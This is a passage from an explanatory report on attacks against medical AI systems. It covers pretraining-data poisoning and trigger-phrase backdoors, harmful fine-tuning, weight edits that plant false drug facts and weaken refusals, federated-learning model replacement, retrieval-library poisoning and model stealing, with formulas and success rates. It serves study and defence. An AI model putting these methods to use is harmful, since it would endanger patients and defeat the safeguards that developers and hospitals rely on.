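The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of flagged passages that were actually harmful, was 85.7%. Neither number measures how often the check flags harmless passages.

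According to the supplement, 80.3% of flagged passages were harmful, and the check classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. For these figures to be consistent with the check catching 91.9% of harmful passages, about 714 of every 1,000 test passages must have been harmful and 286 harmless. The check flagged about 657 of the harmful passages and 161 of the harmless ones, so it raised a false alarm on 56% of harmless passages.

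A working service would have far fewer harmful answers than the test did. If 70 in every 1,000 were harmful, the check would catch 64 of them and wrongly flag about 520 of the other 930. Nearly nine in ten flagged answers would be false alarms, and a clinician reviewing them would have to read more than half of the chatbot's answers.

Extracting the claims seems to be the weakest step. When the team gave the software ready-made triplets, some from the graph and some scrambled to make them false, it was right 99.4% of the time. The test was easy, since the true triplets came from the same graph the software consulted, but the result suggests that better extraction would help a great deal.

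The graph also limits the check. Its triplets don't record doses, dates or a patient's circumstances, so "this drug may treat nausea" can pass even if the patient is pregnant and the drug would harm the fetus. The check also can't detect omissions, such as a failure to advise calling an ambulance. It rejects new treatments that the graph doesn't contain yet, and it may accept outdated ones because software compiled the graph from PubMed, which still holds papers that later research has overturned.

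### A percentage or a fixed number of documents?

Alber and colleagues express the dose as a percentage and scale it up to estimate what the same attack on a larger model would require. They estimate that attacking LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) seems to contradict this. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text, as is usual, but planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data regardless of model size. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest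 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Planted text | Clean and false text together | Documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0035% |
| Backdoor, 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% |
| Vaccine misinformation, 4-billion-parameter model | about 100 billion tokens | 2,000 | 0.001% |

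Souly and colleagues planted random text rather than false facts. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then hundreds of random tokens. A model that had learned the pattern wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise.

That matters because clean text has practically no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing. In the formula from the start of this section, t therefore stays near zero however large the collection grows, and the 250 examples have almost nothing to offset them. For a false claim about vaccines, t includes all the true text about vaccines, which grows with the collection, so the false share shrinks if f stays fixed.

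A third experiment suggests that for some beliefs, as for the trigger, the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one of two rival products, such as Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's, and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted one. Their training recipe implies that a 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at a dose of 0.01%, and that a model 11 times larger trained on about 284,000 at a dose of 0.001%, along with 11 times as much ordinary text. The smaller model's preference moved by 9.5 percentage points and the larger model's by 11.1. Other pairs of models in the study match less closely. The clean models also had almost no preference between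 the products for the planted text to overcome.

A fixed number of false documents is probably enough to corrupt a model on subjects with little coverage on the web, while for well-documented medical facts the number needed probably grows with the amount of training text. These experiments don't settle the question, because none of them kept the number of false medical articles constant while increasing the amount of true text. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* therefore goes too far in treating a few hundred samples as enough for health-care AI in general.

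The amount of false text needed hardly affects an attacker's budget, since 2,000 articles cost $5 and 40,000 cost less than $100. The amount matters more for the work of getting the articles into the training data.

### Filtering the training data

Developers filter web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would get through. They simulated planting text in reader comments on stored copies of web pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that planted text would get through on 0.13% of pages.

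At that rate, an attacker who wanted 2,000 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to try to poison about 1.5 million. Automated posting makes this conceivable, but it takes much more work than spending $5 on articles. The comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than Alber's articles. Someone who publishes whole pages on their own site would have a different success rate.

The filters remove text that is repetitive, badly written or not in English, but they don't check whether it is true, so a fluent false article can pass through. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their web text before training. In Graf's tests, this removed most of the crude attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Preferring trusted sources would help more, particularly in medicine, where PubMed already supplies most of the relevant text. However, developers would lose the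 plain language patients use to describe their symptoms.

### Does later training repair the damage?

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The evidence on whether this removes the effect of planted falsehoods is mixed. In Graf's largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, a dose of 0.1% shifted the preference by 19.0 points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after instruction training. In the smallest model, about 40% of the effect remained. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas, survived two rounds of later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also used a dose of 0.1%, which is a hundred times the smallest dose in Alber's study, and tested lower doses only for a backdoor that makes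 the model produce gibberish.

Alber and colleagues tried to repair their own models by prompting for safe, evidence-based answers, supplying relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these measures significantly reduced harmful content. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied documents, so the first two measures had little chance of working and might work better on a current chatbot.

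Correcting a false fact can also leave damage elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's yes-or-no answers about groups of four. They first trained models on false capitals, then retrained them on the true ones. The retrained models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked it only 10.8% of the time, worse than picking at random. With clean models given the same extra training, the rule picked the right capital 88.4% of the time.

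The result was much milder when the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, with the game finding the right capital 82.7% of the time after correction. Poisoned web text is closer to this case, because an attacker can add pages but can't delete the accurate ones. Even so, a developer who fixes a false drug fact should also test decisions that depend on it, such as whether the model flags a dangerous drug combination.

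### Web search at answer time

Many chatbots now search the web before answering a medical question. A current, accurate page can outweigh a false claim the model learned in training, and the patient can open the link to check the answer. This probably lowers the risk for common conditions, which have plenty of good pages about them.

Search also lets false text reach a model's answers faster, because a planted page can affect them as soon as the search engine lists it. The page doesn't have to survive the filtering of training data or wait for a new model. If a subject has no accurate pages, the search can find only false ones. The next section covers attacks on the reference libraries and fine-tuning data of clinical systems.

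In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg tested roughly this situation by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes how the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for papers not yet peer reviewed. The studies listed the University of Fellowship of the Ring as a funder, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, but ChatGPT and Gemini still treated the disease as real. The chatbots could have picked it up in training or through search. Restricting medical searches to scholarly sources might not have prevented this, since the approved list could easily include a preprint server.

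## How else can wrong answers be planted in a clinical model?

An attacker who plants false text on the web can't be sure it will get past a developer's filters. People closer to a clinical system can corrupt it more directly. They may supply the examples for its final training, pass on the file that holds its parameters, label its images, work at one of the hospitals that jointly train it, or add documents to its reference library.

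### Fine-tuning on corrupted answers

Many medical chatbots are general language models fine-tuned on medical questions and answers. Fine-tuning uses the same training objective as pretraining but far fewer examples, so each corrupted example has more influence. Whoever prepares the examples can change the model's advice, and so can a supplier who fine-tunes a model and offers it for download.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a test on 1,200 discharge notes from intensive care patients. For each patient, the team prepared a normal and a harmful answer to three questions: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to give, and which tests to order. The harmful answers were to argue against the vaccine, to prescribe ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (which can cause serious bleeding), and to order unnecessary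 scans. The team then fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the notes, with either the normal or the harmful answers, and tested them on the other 200.

| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | GPT-4o, normal answers | GPT-4o, harmful answers | Llama-3.3 70B, normal answers | Llama-3.3 70B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| The dangerous drug pair | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
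| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Some of the advice was dangerous given the patient's condition, such as ibuprofen for people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also gave plausible reasons for it. When the team asked GPT-4 to tell harmful answers from normal ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would get about half right, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly every harmful answer.

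The attack needed a lot of corrupted data. When the team mixed the two sets of answers, harmful advice became more common as the share of harmful answers rose. For CT and X-rays, this increase levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were harmful, and the study found no small share that was enough for the attack to work. This fits the formula in the previous section, since these harmful answers have no trigger and compete with normal answers to the same question. Someone who slips a few bad examples into a hospital's own data would probably achieve much less than a supplier who controls all of it.

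The change hardly affected scores on ordinary exams. GPT-4o trained only on the harmful drug answers scored 80.2% on MedQA, against 80.8% for its clean counterpart. The vaccine model's score fell slightly on another exam, MedMCQA, from 73.6% to 69.9%. That drop is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a hospital that buys a model could not measure such a drop, because it has no clean counterpart to compare the model with.

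The simplest check is to ask the model the questions it will get in use. The harmful advice appeared with ordinary patients, so a test of vaccine advice would have exposed it. The hospital still needs to know what a normal answer looks like, because Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8.0% of patients without any tampering. Fine-tuning on normal answers raised that to 86.6%.

The team also found signs of tampering in the weights, the parameters by which a model multiplies its inputs. It had fine-tuned the open models with low-rank adapters, which leave each original weight matrix W alone and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

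W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the adapter is 64 numbers wide, as in the study, A and B together hold about 1 million numbers, while W holds 67 million. In Llama-3.3 70B, the largest values in the adapters grew as the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 50% to 100%, especially in B. This is a promising clue, but a hospital would need a clean adapter for comparison to tell whether the values are unusually large. Slightly shrinking the weights reduced unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but helped less with other tasks.

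Another possible check is to reword each question before the model sees it, because an answer that depends on the exact wording of the training prompts may change. Rewording reduced the attack's success by an average of 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama-3.3. When the attacker had also trained on reworded questions, it reduced success by 10% for GPT-4o and didn't help Llama-3.3.

### Editing a fact in the weights

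An attacker who has the model's file can change a single fact without any training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* by altering about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer.

Parts of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents a subject, such as insulin, goes in as a key k. Multiplying it by a weight matrix W produces a value v, which represents what the model associates with that subject, such as treating high blood sugar. The attacker first searches for a value v* that makes the model write the false claim, then changes W so that the same key produces v*. In simplified form, the new matrix is

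W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any key at right angles to k, the added term is zero and the output stays the same. An edit can therefore reverse one fact while barely affecting unrelated ones.

Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements. On average, the edits made the false completion much more likely and the true one less likely, even when the team reworded the prompt. The error also spread to related text. After an edit about nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, the model's output described it in several contexts as a treatment for high blood sugar. The edits disturbed fewer unrelated answers than ordinary fine-tuning on the same false statements did.

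General performance did not change, but the team measured it by how well the model predicted ordinary text, and one wrong drug fact would hardly affect that average. Even an exam question about the edited fact may not reveal the edit. In another test, the team wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the US medical licensing exam, and used them to alter Llama-3 8B. The model's answers changed in only 36.0% of cases.

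The same technique can also weaken a model's safeguards. Linking sensitive topics to a compliant opening phrase raised the share of forbidden requests that Llama-3 answered from 2% to 58%.

Anyone can download an open model, edit it and re-upload it under a convincing name. Hospitals that want to keep patient data in-house are likely to use open models, and Han and colleagues point out that groups often fine-tune a shared model and re-upload it for others. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, will reveal any difference from the file the original developer published. But it can't show whether a fine-tuned model has been tampered with, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the file.

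### A small mark that changes a label

The same error is harder to find if it appears only when the attacker triggers it. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and gives them all the same label, whatever they show. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of a tiny pattern of pixels in one corner. The model learns that the mark predicts the label and, as with the trigger phrase in the previous section, no clean example contradicts this link. If the label is "benign", the attacker can later add the mark to a photograph of a melanoma and get the model to classify it as benign.

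The trigger can be invisible. In February 2024, *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* described a trigger hidden in an image's frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that make up the picture. The tests included a collection of skin-lesion photographs. More than 99% of attempts with the trigger succeeded, while accuracy on clean photographs was above 70% with or without the attack. Records without images can carry a trigger too. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the pattern of missing values in hospital records as the trigger. Gaps are common in such records, so an odd combination of them would not stand out.

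The attacker needs to be able to add training examples with false labels, and a technician, pathology assistant or research coordinator may have that access as part of the job. Tests on clean images can't detect the backdoor, and although a review of the training data can, it takes a lot of work. If 250 of a million images carry false labels, a random audit of 1,000 images has a 22% chance of including at least one, and the audit would have to cover about 12,000 to raise that chance to 95%. The reviewer would then have to recognise a single wrong label as sabotage rather than a mistake.

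### One dishonest hospital in a shared model

Nobody can carry out that audit in federated learning, where hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. A server sends the current model w to every hospital. Each one trains a copy on its own patients and returns the result, and the server averages the copies, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data:

new model = Σ (nₖ/N) · wₖ

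Here wₖ is the copy from hospital k, nₖ is its number of training examples, and N is the total.

An honest average dilutes one bad copy, but a dishonest hospital can compensate for this. *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes the technique, called model replacement. Suppose training is nearly finished, so the honest hospitals return copies almost identical to w. The attacker, hospital a, wants the shared model to become w*, a version with a backdoor. It returns

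w + (N/nₐ)(w* − w)

The server multiplies the difference by nₐ/N when it averages, which cancels the attacker's factor and leaves w*. With five hospitals of equal size, the attacker only has to multiply its change by five. An outsider could do the same by breaking into a hospital's computer or registering a fake participant.

Fime and colleagues, whose five-hospital simulation appeared in an earlier section, also tested backdoors. The table compares three ways of combining the hospitals' copies of the model. FedAvg is the plain average described above, FedProx penalises each copy for moving far from the shared model, and FedBN leaves some layers out of the average. Success means the model gave the attacker's label to an image with the trigger. The ranges cover three attack strengths.

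| Method and images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy on clean images after the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, bowel tissue | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| FedAvg, kidney cells | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx, bowel tissue | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 51–56% |
| FedProx, kidney cells | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–100% |
| FedBN, kidney cells | 41.7% | 41.2–41.9% | 97–99.7% |

The FedAvg attacks would have been the easiest to catch, even though they look the most successful, because any routine test would have shown the loss of accuracy. On kidney cells, the attacked FedAvg model scored exactly 32.07% at all three attack strengths. A model that gave every image the same answer would produce this pattern, and if that answer was the attacker's label, the attack would count as 100% successful even if the trigger had no effect. The FedProx and FedBN results on kidney cells are more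 worrying, since the backdoor worked almost every time and accuracy hardly changed. But those models were already wrong more than half the time before the attack, so no hospital would use them.

A dishonest hospital may also want to ruin the model. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues studied this in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (2026), using a model that turns brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres trained the model, and the researchers replaced one centre's images with noise. They measured the average error in Hounsfield units, the scale of CT brightness, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. When they did this to the largest centre's images, the error at the other three rose from 87–119 units to 740–790, which made the scans useless.

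Taking the median instead of the average largely solved this. If four centres return 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one parameter, the average is 13.3, but the median is 1.15 and would stay there however large the false value was. With the median, errors under the same attack were between 85 and 127 units, although errors on one centre's scans were still about 30 units higher than normal.

Weak sabotage was harder to stop. When the team blended in only 10% noise, the median often did no better than the average, probably because a slightly noisy centre looks much like one with a different scanner. With plain averaging, 10% noise from the largest centre raised the error from 107 to 121 units at a fifth hospital that had taken no part in training. Raggio and colleagues warn that routine checks might miss this distortion, which would feed into the calculation of a patient's radiation dose.

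Protecting privacy can make poisoning harder to detect. In secure aggregation, each hospital masks its copy of the model so that the server can calculate only the sum of all the copies. This hides information about patients, but it also prevents the server from calculating a median or identifying an extreme copy.

### Are a few hundred samples enough?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in January 2026, claims that 100 to 500 corrupted samples can compromise health-care AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, regardless of how much clean data the developer uses. The article analyses 41 earlier studies and runs no new attack. Its eight attack scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers rate their confidence as medium for five of them and low for three. They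 also estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months.

The evidence for medical images is limited. The figures for the most common type of image classifier come mainly from a 2019 study of general image recognition. For vision transformers, a newer design, the article cites a 2018 paper that predates the design.

The argument for a fixed number is that a model trained for three to five passes over data with 250 corrupted samples processes a corrupted sample 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean ones there are. This is reasonable for an artificial trigger, which clean data don't contradict. But in the article's opening example, a scanner model learns from 250 images out of a million to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups, and clean data do contradict that. If the million images include 5,000 correctly labelled cancers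 from the targeted group, the 250 false ones make up only 4.8% of the group's cancers and are unlikely to have much effect. The fine-tuning experiment supports this objection, since its harmful answers had no trigger and had to make up a large share of the data. A few hundred samples may well be enough to plant a backdoor, but the article doesn't show that they can make a model fail a whole group of patients.

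Its main proposal for detection is to run several models from different suppliers and investigate when their outputs start to differ more than usual, particularly for one group of patients. Poisoning one supplier's data would leave the other suppliers' models unaffected. The idea is sensible, but the researchers have not tested it against poisoning, and they don't know how many false alarms it would raise or what it would cost. It would also fail if all the suppliers had started from the same corrupted public model.

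### Planting items in a reference library

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets an attacker change a model's answers without touching its parameters. The hospital keeps a library of past images with their reports. When a doctor submits a new X-ray, the software compares it with every item in the library, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = q·d / (|q||d|)

Here q is the list of numbers that an image encoder produces for the new image, and d is the list it produces for an item in the library. The software passes the highest-scoring items to a vision-language model, which uses their reports as evidence. An attacker therefore needs to plant an item with a high-scoring image and a misleading report.

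Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, imagined a library that accepts regular contributions from users. They added false chest X-rays and reports, then measured the answers of LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model, by F1 score, as in the previous section's knowledge-graph check. On one collection, a clean library raised the score from 58.0 to 79.0. With 15% poisoning the score fell to 59.3, and with 35% it fell to 51.4, lower than with no library. False reports did more damage than false images. In one example, the model found signs of pneumonia in the right lung before the poisoning but described the lungs as clear afterward.

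Few attackers could corrupt a third of a hospital's library, but Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, needed only 40 items, less than 1% of each library, and did not know what doctors would ask. Chest X-rays look much alike, so the lists of numbers that represent them form dense clusters, which the attack exploited. The team divided a sample of similar images into 40 clusters and added faint noise to one image in each, moving its numbers towards the cluster's centre, where they would be close to many future queries. A language model then rewrote the attached reports, for instance by making a finding sound less urgent or replacing a disease with one that looks similar. Obvious errors would have worked less well, because a model with medical knowledge may reject them.

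On one chest X-ray collection, a planted item was the top result for 33% of queries. At least one planted item appeared in the top three for 61% of queries and in the top five for 76%. The next table shows GPT-5's accuracy when it received only the top result, on a scale where 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

| Task | No library | Clean library | Library with planted items | Only queries that retrieved one |
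|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, X-ray collection 1 | 88% | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Yes/no questions, X-ray collection 2 | 61% | 73% | 63% | 50% |
| Multiple choice, X-ray collection 2 | 75% | 81% | 70% | 44% |
| Classifying bowel tissue | 31% | 69% | 49% | 30% |

Across all models and tasks, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average. That modest average includes many queries that never retrieved a planted item, so the last column is a closer estimate of the risk to a patient whose scan does retrieve one, although those scans may also have been harder than average. The false reports affected GPT-5 least on the first collection, where it did well without a library, and most on bowel tissue, where it depended on the library.

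The attacker must be able to add items to the library. Staff who archive cases can do this, and so can anyone whose material enters through an automatic feed. The attacker also needs a sample of similar images, but Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get one by querying the service repeatedly. Preparing all 40 items took about three hours on one machine.

Zuo and colleagues recommend rejecting items whose image and report don't match, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues tested a version of it. When the software retrieved five items, this was the most effective of their seven filters, reducing the share of affected queries from 76% to 58%. Most of the others made little difference because the planted images resemble typical X-rays and the planted reports resemble real ones.

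Human reviewers did poorly too. Two doctoral students in medicine searched 200 reports for planted ones. Their average F1 score was 0.09 out of 1 when two reports were planted and 0.49 when 20 were. The students saw only the text, so a radiologist who compared each report with its image might do better.

Zuo and colleagues also suggest keeping a signed record of who added each item to the library and being able to restore an earlier version. These measures do not prevent an attack, but they make the damage easier to repair. A hospital that finds one planted report can remove everything from the same contributor that day, whereas a model with corrupted weights has to be replaced or retrained.

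## Can a diagnostic model be copied by someone who can only query it?

An attacker can copy a model using only an ordinary account and the answers the model gives, without changing the model, its training data or its reference library. This is called model extraction, or model stealing. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) credits Tramèr and colleagues with showing in 2016 that outsiders could replicate cloud models this way. In the medical experiments so far, the copies were usually worse than the originals, but some were good enough to be useful.

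### How answers become a copy

A copier has images but no diagnoses to train on, so she uses the original model's answers instead. She adjusts the parameters of her own model, h′, to make this sum as small as possible:

L(h′(x₁), h(x₁)) + … + L(h′(x_N), h(x_N))

Here h is the original model, x₁ to x_N are the N images the copier sent, and L is the loss, which is small when the two models give the same answer. The copy also learns the original's mistakes, because the copier can't tell which answers are wrong.

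How closely a copy must match the original model depends on what the copy is for. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* distinguishes copying for accuracy, where the copy has to solve the same task, from copying for fidelity, where it has to reproduce the original's answers, including the wrong ones. A company that wants a cheap rival product needs accuracy, while someone who wants to rehearse an attack needs fidelity.

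How much a copier learns from each query also depends on the form of the answer. If the linear model from the section on altered images returns its probability p, a copier can calculate the score s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives one linear equation in the model's 50,176 unknown weights. With 50,176 suitable images, the copier can solve for every weight exactly. If the service returns just "benign" or "malignant", the copier learns only which side of the threshold each image falls on. Deep networks have no such simple solution, so copiers train an imitation instead.

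Medical models are attractive to copy because correct labels are hard to obtain. For *Surpassing the Human Accuracy* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a team in northern India collected 1,255 gallbladder ultrasound images from 218 patients. Biopsies confirmed the diagnoses, and expert radiologists outlined the gallbladder in every image. Someone copying a model trained on such data needs only unlabelled images and an account that can query it.

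An attacker can also use a copy as a surrogate to prepare altered images without the service detecting the trial runs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes an early experiment, outside medicine, in which an attacker built a copy using only the labels the original returned, and over 84% of the inputs prepared on that copy misled the original. A copy can also help an attacker infer facts about the patients in the training data, which the next section covers.

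### Copying a gallbladder cancer model

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied RadFormer, a model trained on the Indian collection to sort gallbladder ultrasound images into normal, benign and malignant. The attacker did not know the model's design or training data, but could send it 5,000 images and received only the top label for each.

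The images came from 64 ultrasound videos containing 15,800 frames, so about 10,800 frames remained after the queries. Earlier methods ignored such leftovers, but Raj and colleagues used them in two stages:

1. They trained a first copy on the queried frames and the original's answers.
2. They trained a second copy on all the frames. For the queried ones, it learned from both the original's labels and the first copy's probabilities. For the others, it learned from the probabilities of the first copy and of a slowly updated average of its own earlier versions. The team skipped any unqueried frame on which the first copy was less than 95% confident.

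The probabilities help because they contain more information than a label. For example, "70% malignant, 25% benign" shows that a frame resembles both categories, which the label "malignant" would hide. The average of earlier versions keeps the second copy from drifting after one unusual batch. With the same network design and randomly chosen queries, the extra stage raised accuracy from 71.31% to 77.05% in the best case. With another design, the gain was less than one percentage point.

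The table compares the original model, two of its 11 copies, and two radiologists whom Basu and colleagues tested on the same image set. The models' cancer-or-not figures are derived from their sensitivity and specificity.

| | Accuracy, three categories | Accuracy, cancer or not | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.16% | 91.0% | 92.86% | 90.00% | – |
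| Most accurate copy | 77.05% | 81.1% | 90% | 76% | 77.05% |
| Copy with highest agreement | 72.95% | 79.5% | 81% | 79% | 80.33% |
| Radiologist A | 70.0% | 81.6% | 70.7% | 87.3% | – |
| Radiologist B | 68.3% | 78.4% | 73.2% | 81.1% | – |

The most accurate copy was not the one that matched the original most closely, so someone preparing attacks might choose a different copy from someone who wants a product. Raj and colleagues did not test whether altered images prepared using any of these copies would fool the original.

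### Did the copy outperform radiologists?

Raj and colleagues call it "a significant achievement" that their copy beat the radiologists, with 77% accuracy against 70%. The comparison doesn't support much.

The test set has only 122 images, and the copy was right on 94 of them (77%). A standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 69% to 84%, which includes the better radiologist's 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because the test set probably covers only about 20 people, given that the collection has almost six images per patient. The 77% is also the best of 11 results, five of which were below 70%.

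The copy loses its lead when the question is only whether the patient has cancer. It scored 81.1%, between the two radiologists' scores. It missed fewer cancers than either of them but wrongly flagged 24% of the images without cancer, compared with 13% and 19% for the radiologists. Whether the copy or the radiologists did better depends on whether a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy does more harm. The radiologists also had to judge single still images without information about the patient, which is not how they normally work.

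### How realistic was the attack?

The copier in this experiment had unusually suitable images. According to *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning of Image Representations from Ultrasound Videos* (Basu, Singla and colleagues, 2022), the ultrasound videos used for the copying came from the same hospital and the same model of scanner as the original model's training images. Only permanent staff of an institution can request the videos, and they have to sign an agreement. A dishonest academic could easily meet these conditions, but the images are not freely available to everyone.

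One reviewer of Raj and colleagues' 2024 conference version objected that 5,000 queries is not a "limited" budget in medicine. It is more than four times the number of images used to train the original model. Raj and colleagues answered that attacks on everyday image classifiers can need millions of queries, and that unlabelled images are easy to collect. Both points are fair. Someone copying a model would need to compare the price of 5,000 queries with the price of biopsies and expert labels, and the experiment doesn't estimate either.

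Copying worked less well on a second model, which detects COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia in lung ultrasound. The original was right 89.91% of the time, and the three copies between 63.87% and 65.97%. The two-stage method produced the least accurate copy, which recognised only 33% of COVID-19 images, compared with 83% for the original.

Poorly matched images can make copying harder still. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an attempt to copy a classifier of tissue slides using everyday pictures and images of a different kind of tissue. The copies reached 37.06% and 40.15% accuracy. Such results are hard to compare because studies give the copier different images, numbers of queries and types of answer. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counts more than 40 works on copying image classifiers and finds no established way to evaluate them.

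### Copying a report writer with everyday photographs

In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) copied CheXagent, a vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters that writes reports on chest X-rays. Their method, ADA-STEAL, uses no medical images and starts from 500 pictures in CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs of everyday things.

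An attacker can use everyday photographs to copy a classifier because the classifier has to put every picture into one of its categories, and each answer reveals something about the boundaries between them. A model that writes reports can choose from a whole vocabulary instead, and when given a photograph of a mushroom, it tends to produce a short, repetitive report that rarely mentions disease. A copy trained on such reports would learn to write similar ones even for sick patients.

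ADA-STEAL makes the reports more varied by altering the photographs:

1. The attacker sends the photographs to the original and trains a copy on the reports.
2. A separate, freely available language model writes varied descriptions of chest X-rays, most of them abnormal.
3. The attacker uses the copy's gradient to add noise to each photograph, so that the copy becomes more likely to write one of these descriptions.
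4. She sends the altered photographs to the original and adds its new reports to the training data.

Repeating the process brought the total to 1,500 queries. When noise was added to one mushroom image, CheXagent's report described an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The invented descriptions only guide the noise, and the copy learns from the original model's reports, so errors in the descriptions do less damage. The noise can also be much stronger than in an attack on a patient's scan, since no doctor will look at the image.

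The team tested the copies on real chest X-rays from two collections, MIMIC-CXR and IU X-Ray, and compared the copies' reports with radiologists' reports. The table gives each score as a share of the original model's score, with MIMIC-CXR first.

| Attacker's model | Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | Similar meaning (BERTScore) | Matching findings (RadGraph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, before copying | 55% / 44% | 15% / 19% | 4% / 1% |
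| General model, plain photographs | 76% / 71% | 85% / 82% | 60% / 54% |
| General model, ADA-STEAL | 88% / 93% | 92% / 90% | 75% / 74% |
| Model with CheXagent's design, ADA-STEAL | 93% / 83% | 84% / 89% | 90% / 99% |

The last row overstates how well the attack works. The model in that row was a version of CheXagent whose language component had lost its medical training, but it apparently kept the rest of the original. An outsider would not start with those parts, so the row above is a better guide.

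A copied model can score high on text similarity and still write medically wrong reports. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two reports share in the same order. Suppose a radiologist writes "There is no evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and the copy writes "There is evidence of pneumothorax". The copy scores 91 out of 100, although it reverses the meaning. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words and can also miss a small but crucial difference.

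RadGraph is more informative because it extracts the findings from both reports and compares them. But the original model scored only 20.7 out of 100 on one collection and 26.1 on the other, so even the copy with 99% of its score matched few of the radiologists' findings. Shen and colleagues also copied a weaker medical model, Med-Flamingo. That copy reached 134% of Med-Flamingo's score for wording and 112% for meaning, but only 44% for findings.

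The experiment therefore shows that an outsider with few resources can teach a general model to write in the style of a radiology report and include some of the right content, but not that the copy can diagnose patients. No radiologist assessed the reports, and the team left out CheXbert, a standard measure based on the diseases a report mentions, because they considered it unreliable for this kind of text.

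### What a copied chatbot may lose

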